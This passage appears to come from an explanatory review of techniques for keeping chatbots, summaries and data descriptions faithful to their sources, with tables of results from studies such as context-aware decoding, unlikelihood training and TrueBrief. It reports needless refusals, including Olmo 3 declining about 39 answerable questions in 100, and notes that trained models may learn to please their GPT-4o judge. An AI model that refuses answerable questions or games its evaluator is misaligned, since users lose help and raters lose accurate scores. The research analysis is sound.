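Support improved for all five models, and the second judge found gains too. Scores varied considerably between documents, so a change as small as 0.1 could be due to chance. Coverage usually fell by 0.2 points or less. The repair could hardly be complete, since the detector's F1 for unfaithful turns was only 67.3%. Dutta and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired scripts were still enjoyable to listen to, although enjoyment is the main reason to turn a document into a podcast.

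### A claim of zero hallucination

In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) claims to have eliminated hallucination in some models. Pandya trained six small models, with 250 million to 7 billion parameters, to answer in English and Hindi from numbered passages. The replies in the training data cited these passages by number, with phrases such as "According to". After training on English conversations, the two smallest Flan-T5 models had a hallucination rate of 0.0%.

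An entailment model produced this figure, and nobody checked the replies by hand. Pandya acknowledges that human judges might find otherwise, and several of the study's own results suggest that they would:

- **The rate was already close to zero.** Before any training, the smallest model had a rate of 0.5%, although its replies had little in common with the expected ones. A measure that finds almost nothing wrong with such replies can't show much improvement.
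- **Another measure disagrees.** The study also scored how consistent the replies were with the facts, again using an entailment model. The Flan-T5 models scored only about 0.1 out of 1 after training, which is hard to reconcile with an absence of unsupported claims.
- **One model reached zero without citing anything.** Llama 3.2 1B had a rate of 0.0% in English but no longer produced any citations in that language. Pandya concludes that it avoided hallucination by being non-committal.
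- **The sample replies contain apparent errors.** The same Llama model confirmed a restaurant booking with a different reference number from the one in the expected reply. In a Hindi reply about the colour black, it cited a passage as stating that "I didn't know", which is a personal remark presented as a fact from the source.

A correct-looking citation doesn't prove that the model used the passage either. Pandya removed the cited passages and counted how many of the citations disappeared. About 90% did for the two smallest Flan-T5 models, but none did for Mistral 7B, so it had learned where a citation usually goes without depending on the passage it cited. In the Harbour Hotel example, such a model could attach a source number to "WiFi is free" even after someone had deleted the source.

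The study shows that small models can learn the form of a citation. The zero result is better evidence of how the measure works than of how the chatbots behave.

### Teaching a chatbot to decline

FaithDial also gave models many examples of how to admit that a document doesn't contain the answer. A linguist examined 45 of its conversations and found that 48% included something the snippet couldn't answer. Half of the resulting admissions followed factual questions about the topic, 30% personal questions and 20% requests for an opinion.

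Dziri and colleagues then tested two models on 200 unanswerable questions. T5 trained on FaithDial, with extra training, responded appropriately to 83.2% of them, compared with 33.3% for T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia with loss truncation. The models differed in both data and training method, so the rewritten conversations may not explain the whole difference. The test included no answerable questions, so it can't show whether the better model declined too often.

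That risk is real, as Becker and colleagues' biographies and Zhang and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 7B showed.

How much this matters depends on how many of the users' questions the documents answer. Suppose the hotel's documents answer 80 of every 100 questions. At the error rates Zhang and colleagues measured, Olmo 3 would give about two unsupported answers and needlessly decline about 39 questions. Qwen3.6 27B with reasoning would give about 11 unsupported answers but needlessly decline only two, and most hotels would probably prefer it. If the documents answered only 20 of every 100 questions, Olmo 3 would make about ten errors of each kind, while Qwen3.6 would give about 45 unsupported answers.

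FaithDial's style of refusal may be more helpful than only saying that the documents don't contain the answer. A reply such as "The documents don't mention WiFi, but they do say that the hotel has 40 rooms" at least gives the user some information. But it can also seem evasive, particularly if the user doesn't care how many rooms there are.

None of these training methods teaches a chatbot to ask what an ambiguous question means. Many of FaithDial's rewritten replies end with a question, such as whether the user has ever watched people surf, but these questions are meant to keep the conversation going. Rosenthal and colleagues found that instructions alone aren't enough either.

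Training a chatbot to ask for clarification only when needed would require ambiguous questions paired with clarifying replies, and clear questions paired with direct answers. Without the clear questions, the chatbot might learn to answer a question about room prices by asking which room the guest means, even when every room costs the same.

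## What keeps summaries and data descriptions to their sources?

A summary can avoid errors by copying sentences from the article, and a data description can avoid them by reporting only two fields of the record, but neither text would be much use. A fair test of any method therefore measures both how many errors the text contains and how much of the source it covers.

### Removing bad training pairs

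Before training a system on pairs of sources and reference texts, developers can remove the pairs whose reference text contains facts the source doesn't support. This works best when such pairs are rare. In XSum they are so common that a strict filter would discard most of the dataset. Huang and colleagues describe a finer method from 2021, in which Goyal and Durrett identified the words in reference summaries that stated unsupported facts and ignored only those words during training.

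Loss truncation, the method of Kang and Hashimoto, doesn't need a detector. It relies on their finding that headlines with new facts are harder for a model to predict. In their sample, more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained facts missing from the text. The method has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the pairs for a while. Losses mean little at first, and even a bad pair can teach the model to write fluently.
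2. Track the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that separates the worst fraction *c* from the rest.
3. Continue training, but skip every example above the cutoff.

Kang and Hashimoto also give a mathematical reason for dropping these examples. They measure a model by its total variation distance (TV) from the human writers. TV is 0 if nobody could tell the model's texts from human ones and 1 if an ideal judge always could. They prove that

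TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p) + 2*c* + *c*²

where p_t is the distribution of human texts after the cut and p is the model's distribution. Suppose a model perfectly imitates 80% of the human texts and never produces the other 20%. The ordinary loss is infinite, although the distance is only 0.2. With *c* set to 0.2, the KL term is zero and the formula gives an upper limit of 0.66. This limit is loose, but training can now favour a model that leaves the bad texts out.

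People rated the resulting headlines as more factually accurate than those from ordinary training, and about as accurate as the human-written ones. Matching the human-written headlines is a modest standard, since many of them also contained unsupported facts.

A high loss is also an imperfect sign of hallucination. A faithful headline full of rare names may be hard to predict, so the method could drop it. A stock phrase such as "near the station" is easy to predict, so it could stay in the training data even when the source doesn't support it.

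### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Filtering can't help someone who prompts a model that is already trained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding for this case. At each step, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. The method then combines the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with source − α × score without source

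A standard function called softmax turns the adjusted scores into probabilities. The effect is to multiply each word's ordinary probability by

(probability with source ÷ probability without source)^α

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Words that the source makes more likely gain, and words that the model would have written anyway lose. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose a model is summarising the Harbour Hotel document and has written "The Harbour Hotel has 40 rooms and". The probabilities below are invented, and α is 0.5, the value Shi and colleagues used for summaries.

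| Next word | With the document | Without the document | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" (as in "free WiFi") | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| "moderate" (as in "moderate prices") | 40% | 10% | 61% |
| "a" (as in "a pool") | 10% | 30% | 4% |

"Free" was the likeliest word before the adjustment. "Moderate" overtakes it because the document made "moderate" four times as likely.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on news articles. The next table shows three of the models' scores on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency. Higher scores are better.

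| Model | CNN/Daily Mail, ordinary | CNN/Daily Mail, adjusted | XSum, ordinary | XSum, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 77.8 | 84.1 | 47.2 | 64.9 |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 | 87.8 | 47.7 | 66.4 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 90.4 | 93.1 | 29.8 | 35.0 |

In one example, an article reported the death of the Irish actor Lally. Ordinary decoding produced a summary that called him "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, details that were not in the article. With the adjustment, the summary described him as best known for *Glenroe* and *Ballykissangel*, two programmes the article mentions.

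The gain was smallest for Flan-T5, the only one of the three trained to follow instructions. Current models have had far more of that training, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The method also needs the model to make two sets of predictions for every word. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a fixed α works poorly when some words in a text depend on the source much more than others. It describes a later version that compares the two sets of predictions at each step to estimate how relevant the source is.

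Context-aware decoding is less promising for describing data. A model is probably more likely to write "no WiFi" when given a record with a blank WiFi field than when given no record, so context-aware decoding could strengthen the error. It also doesn't help a model choose between 840 guests and 790, because the record makes both numbers more likely.

### Training on marked errors

A model can also learn from its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues used the summaries that GPT-4o had checked for unsupported words as training data. Of these 111,897 summaries of news articles and short chats, 47,678 contained at least one marked error. They trained the four small models that had written them on the faithful summaries, and compared three ways of also using the marked words:

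- **Gradient ascent** reverses the usual training objective for the marked words, so that the model learns to make them less likely.
- **Unlikelihood training** adds a penalty of −log(1 − *p*) for each marked word, where *p* is the probability the model gives it.
- **Task vector negation** trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It adds part of the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

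The table shows how GPT-4o rated the models' summaries of chats for consistency with the source, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

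The smallest model's rating fell slightly with task vector negation, although Huang and colleagues write that every method improved every model. Unlikelihood training was the most dependable method. It still worked when the marked errors were weighted heavily in training, whereas gradient ascent then left the model unable to write coherent text.

This may be because gradient ascent keeps pushing a word's probability down however unlikely the word has become, and the model can keep lowering its loss without limit. The unlikelihood penalty approaches zero as the word's probability does, so the push fades once the model has stopped using the word.

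GPT-4o both marked the training errors and rated the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce text that GPT-4o rates highly. AlignScore, a separate measure, also rose for all four models with every method, which makes this less worrying. BARTScore mostly fell, but the researchers distrust it here because it relies on the kind of word probabilities that their training lowers. They also acknowledge that nobody has established how reliable GPT-4o's markings are.

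The chat about the balloons shows that correcting one error can introduce another. When the model was trained only on faithful summaries, its summary wrongly named Robert, rather than Pam, as the person providing the shop's address. Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training both fixed this. With task vector negation, the summary named Pam but said she had already provided the address, which she had not yet done, and that she wanted help with the cooking and cleaning.

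### Teaching small models to prefer faithful summaries

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used preference training on pairs of news summaries. The better summary in each pair came from the dataset. To make the worse one, a program found the names in the better summary and a language model replaced them with false ones. Another model then paraphrased some sentences, adding details that were not in the article. The worse summary therefore contradicted the article and added to it, but kept much of the original style.

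The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β [log(p(good) ÷ p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) ÷ p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a summary, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the good summary relative to that of the bad one.

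Lakara and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on the good summaries alone, using four sizes of Qwen2.5. GPT-4o split each summary into statements, checked them against the article, and rated the summary's completeness from 1 to 5.

| Model size | Supported statements, untrained | Ordinary training | Preference training | Completeness, untrained | Completeness, preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
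| 0.5B | 72% | 73% | 77% | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| 1.5B | 81% | 84% | 86% | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| 3B | 91% | 93% | 93% | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| 7B | 95% | 96% | 96% | 3.30 | 3.80 |

Preference training helped the smallest model most, and it had no advantage over ordinary training once models reached 3 billion parameters. The gain for the smallest model is uncertain because a fuller table in the same study gives the model's untrained score as 74% instead of 72%, and its score after preference training has a standard deviation of four points.

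The design of the bad summaries seemed to matter. For the smallest model, false names alone gave a score of 71%. Adding a few unsupported details raised it to 77%, but adding many instead gave only 71%. Lakara and colleagues suggest that a heavily altered summary differs so much in style that the model learns to recognise the style instead of the errors. Giving the model three bad summaries for each good one worked no better than one.

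A model can produce many flawed summaries even when a high share of its statements are supported. In another test, the researchers counted a summary as hallucinated if fewer than 90% of its statements had support. Of 100 summaries by each trained model, 76 were hallucinated for the 0.5B model, 52 for the 1.5B model and 31 for the 3B model.

Preference training can also make summaries less faithful, as Zahraei and colleagues found with documents that conflict with what a model has learned. The effect depends on which summary in each training pair is marked as preferred. In TrueBrief, it is always the dataset's own summary, so the model learns to prefer that summary even if it contains an unsupported fact.

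### Do these models copy more or say less?

Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tended to be more faithful, since each extra statement is another chance to make a mistake, so they also measured completeness. It stayed about the same or rose with preference training, so their models did not become more faithful by leaving out more of the article.

Copying is harder to rule out as the reason context-aware decoding improves summaries. The method raised LLaMA 30B's score on a version of ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference summaries, from 25.8 to 31.8 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Those reference summaries reuse much of the articles' wording, so a model that copied more would get the same improvement. The method may well encourage copying, because the words whose probability it raises most are often in the source. The three measures that Huang and colleagues used all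 concern faithfulness, so their results don't show whether the method increases copying or whether copying explains the higher ROUGE score.

Researchers could test for copying by counting how many phrases in each summary appear word for word in the article, then comparing systems that copy equally often. If the trained model still made fewer errors, it would have become better at rewording the article faithfully.

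### Using the structure of the data

Developers have more ways to control data descriptions, because a program can tell which fields a record contains. They can clean the reference texts, but in the restaurant experiment the main effect was fewer omissions. Filippova (2020) proposed keeping the unclean texts and labelling each with a value for how much it adds to its record. "The Harbour Hotel has 40 rooms" would get the lowest value, and the same sentence with "near the station" would get a higher one. The model learns from both, and the developer chooses the lowest value when generating text. The control tokens for chatbots work the same way.

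Another option is to plan the content before writing. Puduppully and colleagues (2019) had a neural system choose and order the entries of a basketball table first, then write the report from that plan. For the Harbour Hotel's summer, the plan might be:

(June, guests, 610) → (July, guests, 840) → (August, guests, 790)

The writing step then works from three values instead of the whole record, and a person can check the plan before anyone reads the text. But a model could follow the plan and still word the text badly, for example by writing that guest numbers rose all summer.

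Critic-driven decoding, a 2023 method by Lango and Dušek, checks text as it is generated. A classifier called the critic estimates how likely the text so far is to agree with the data, and the system multiplies each word's probability by a power of that estimate. If the estimate for "The Harbour Hotel has 40 rooms and no" is low, the system may choose a different word instead of "no". KCTS uses a detector in a similar way for chatbots but also explores possible continuations. Both methods depend on the accuracy of their detectors, which must interpret blank fields correctly.

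### A generator written by language models

A more radical solution is to keep the language model away from the data altogether. In their 2025 study, Lango and Dušek used language models to write an ordinary computer program, which then described the data by fixed rules. The models played several roles:

1. A test engineer writes sample inputs and outputs until at least three tests cover every type of fact, such as birthplace.
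2. An architect decides which functions the program needs.
3. A software engineer writes the functions one at a time.
4. An evaluator runs the program on the tests, and a language model judges whether each text matches its data.
5. An analyst examines the failures and sends the work back to the engineer or the architect.

The process stops when the program passes every test or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The process uses no human-written reference texts, so it can't learn from them to add facts. The finished programs average 168 lines of Python. Most of them group the facts by subject, turn each group into a clause and then polish the sentence.

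The experts who checked BART's and Llama's descriptions of 100 WebNLG graphs also checked the descriptions produced by the program that GPT-4.1 wrote. The table adds the program's results and also covers missing facts and awkward wording.

| Problem | BART | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | Program written by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Minor errors, such as misspelt names | 22% | 7% | 0% |
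| Missing facts | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical text | 20% | 22% | 19% |

A count of zero in only 100 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. On the full WebNLG test set, an LLM judge found additions in 2.9% of the program's texts and in 4.4% of Llama's. But on two of the three newer sets of graphs, it found fewer additions in Llama's texts than in the program's. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which may have favoured its own texts. There is therefore strong evidence that the program hallucinates far less than BART, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-prompted large model on ordinary facts.

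The program also handled small changes in the data poorly. Some errors on the newer graphs occurred because the dates were in a different format. On the newer graphs of real facts, the judge rated 73.0% of the program's texts as grammatical, compared with 98.4% of Llama's. The experts had found no such gap on WebNLG.

Its practical advantages are clearer. The program described the whole WebNLG test set in seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor. People can also correct how it handles one type of fact more easily than they can with a neural model. Lango and Dušek gave two software engineers 25 texts with one word highlighted in each and asked which line of code had produced it. They were right every time, taking 9.6 seconds on average. They also fixed all the omissions that the experts had found, almost always within five minutes.

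### Small models taught by a larger one

Weather records and phone specifications are much longer than WebNLG graphs, and a description has to leave out most of the data. Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe such records without human-written examples of the task.

Qwen3 32B, a large model, served as the teacher. For most tasks, it was first trained on WebNLG. The teacher then described 100 real records for each task, along with many altered versions. Some versions had fields removed, so that one hockey record produced 255 inputs. Others had values swapped between records or changed at random. The teacher described the altered values as if they were real, so its texts still had to follow the data. Qwen3 1.7B then learned from the teacher's descriptions.

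The table gives the share of texts with at least one error, as judged by GPT-5.1 on 100 new records per task.

| Task | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Teacher | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a person, company, country or film | 46% | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| Ice hockey report | 73% | 2% | 2% | 26% |
| Phone description | 71% | 38% | 34% | 57% |
| Weather forecast | 99% | 70% | 69% | 49% |
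| Health chart caption | 87% | 28% | 22% | 38% |

The small model made errors in fewer texts than GPT-4.1 on every task except weather forecasts. Song and colleagues chose the best of several trained versions for each task partly by these same scores, which slightly inflates the small model's results. The choice of judge affects the results more. Gemini 2.5 Pro found errors in 58% of the small model's health captions and 96% of its weather forecasts.

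Three of the researchers also checked texts for 60 records. They found fewer errors in the trained model's texts than in the untrained model's on all five tasks. For forecasts, the average number of errors fell from 3.89 to 1.67, but the teacher's texts averaged only 0.78.

Training was much better at preventing additions than contradictions. One trained version averaged 0.05 additions per text across the five tasks, down from 0.53 before training and below GPT-4.1's 0.47. It averaged 0.90 contradictions, down from 1.54, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.14. Nearly all of these contradictions were in forecasts. Training on texts that closely match their data evidently teaches a small model not to embellish, but helps it less in finding the right value in a long record.

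One of the study's sample forecasts contains such an error. The trained model wrote that 3 January would be 7.77°C with moderate rain and that the following day would be 7.46°C with overcast clouds. In the record, the second set of values is for 6 pm on 3 January. The model had apparently labelled the next row as the next day.

The researchers separately had GPT-5.1 rate how much of the important content each text included, from 1 to 5. Coverage rose from 3.20 to 3.85 for phones and from 3.82 to 3.97 for hockey, and hardly changed for health charts and short descriptions. It fell from 2.78 to 2.57 for forecasts, so including less content may explain part of the improvement there. On the other tasks, the model made fewer errors without losing content.

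Judging a teacher by its errors alone can favour one that tells readers less. When Song and colleagues trained the teacher on the restaurant dataset E2E instead of WebNLG, its errors per phone description fell from 0.65 to 0.39, but its coverage also fell, from 3.23 to 2.43.

### Why rules work for records but not for articles

Rules suit data because each field has a fixed meaning. Once a programmer decides that a blank WiFi field means "unknown", the program will never write "no WiFi" for such a hotel. It can also add up the summer's guests exactly, or find that July was the busiest month. If a rule is wrong, the program will repeat the error for every hotel, but correcting one line fixes every description.

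Somebody still has to decide what readers need before writing the rules. This is easy when the program must express every fact in a short graph. For a five-day forecast, the program would need rules for which temperatures to mention and when a change in the wind matters. Somebody could write such rules for a task that stays the same every day, but they would not work for hockey reports.

An article has no fields for rules to read, so a rule-based summariser would first need a model to turn the article into facts. That model could misread the article, and the rules would then repeat the error. It could also reduce a guest's complaint that a hotel charged them twice to (hotel, charged twice, guest), and no later rule could restore the attribution to the guest. Copying whole sentences from the article would keep the attribution, but the summary could no longer combine or condense them.

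Relying on rules would lose even more in conversation. Lango and Dušek also tested their method on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations in which each message is paired with the facts it expresses. The LLM judge found additions in 1.3% of the texts from GPT-4.1's program and 3.0% of those from Llama's. But the programs received the facts for each message and ignored the rest of the conversation, so they did not have to work out what the user wanted. A guest who asks whether the Harbour Hotel would suit a nervous traveller with a large dog needs more than a correct sentence about its 40 rooms. Rules could still help a chatbot answer narrow questions, such as what year the hotel opened, if a language model recognised the question and a program supplied the answer from the record.
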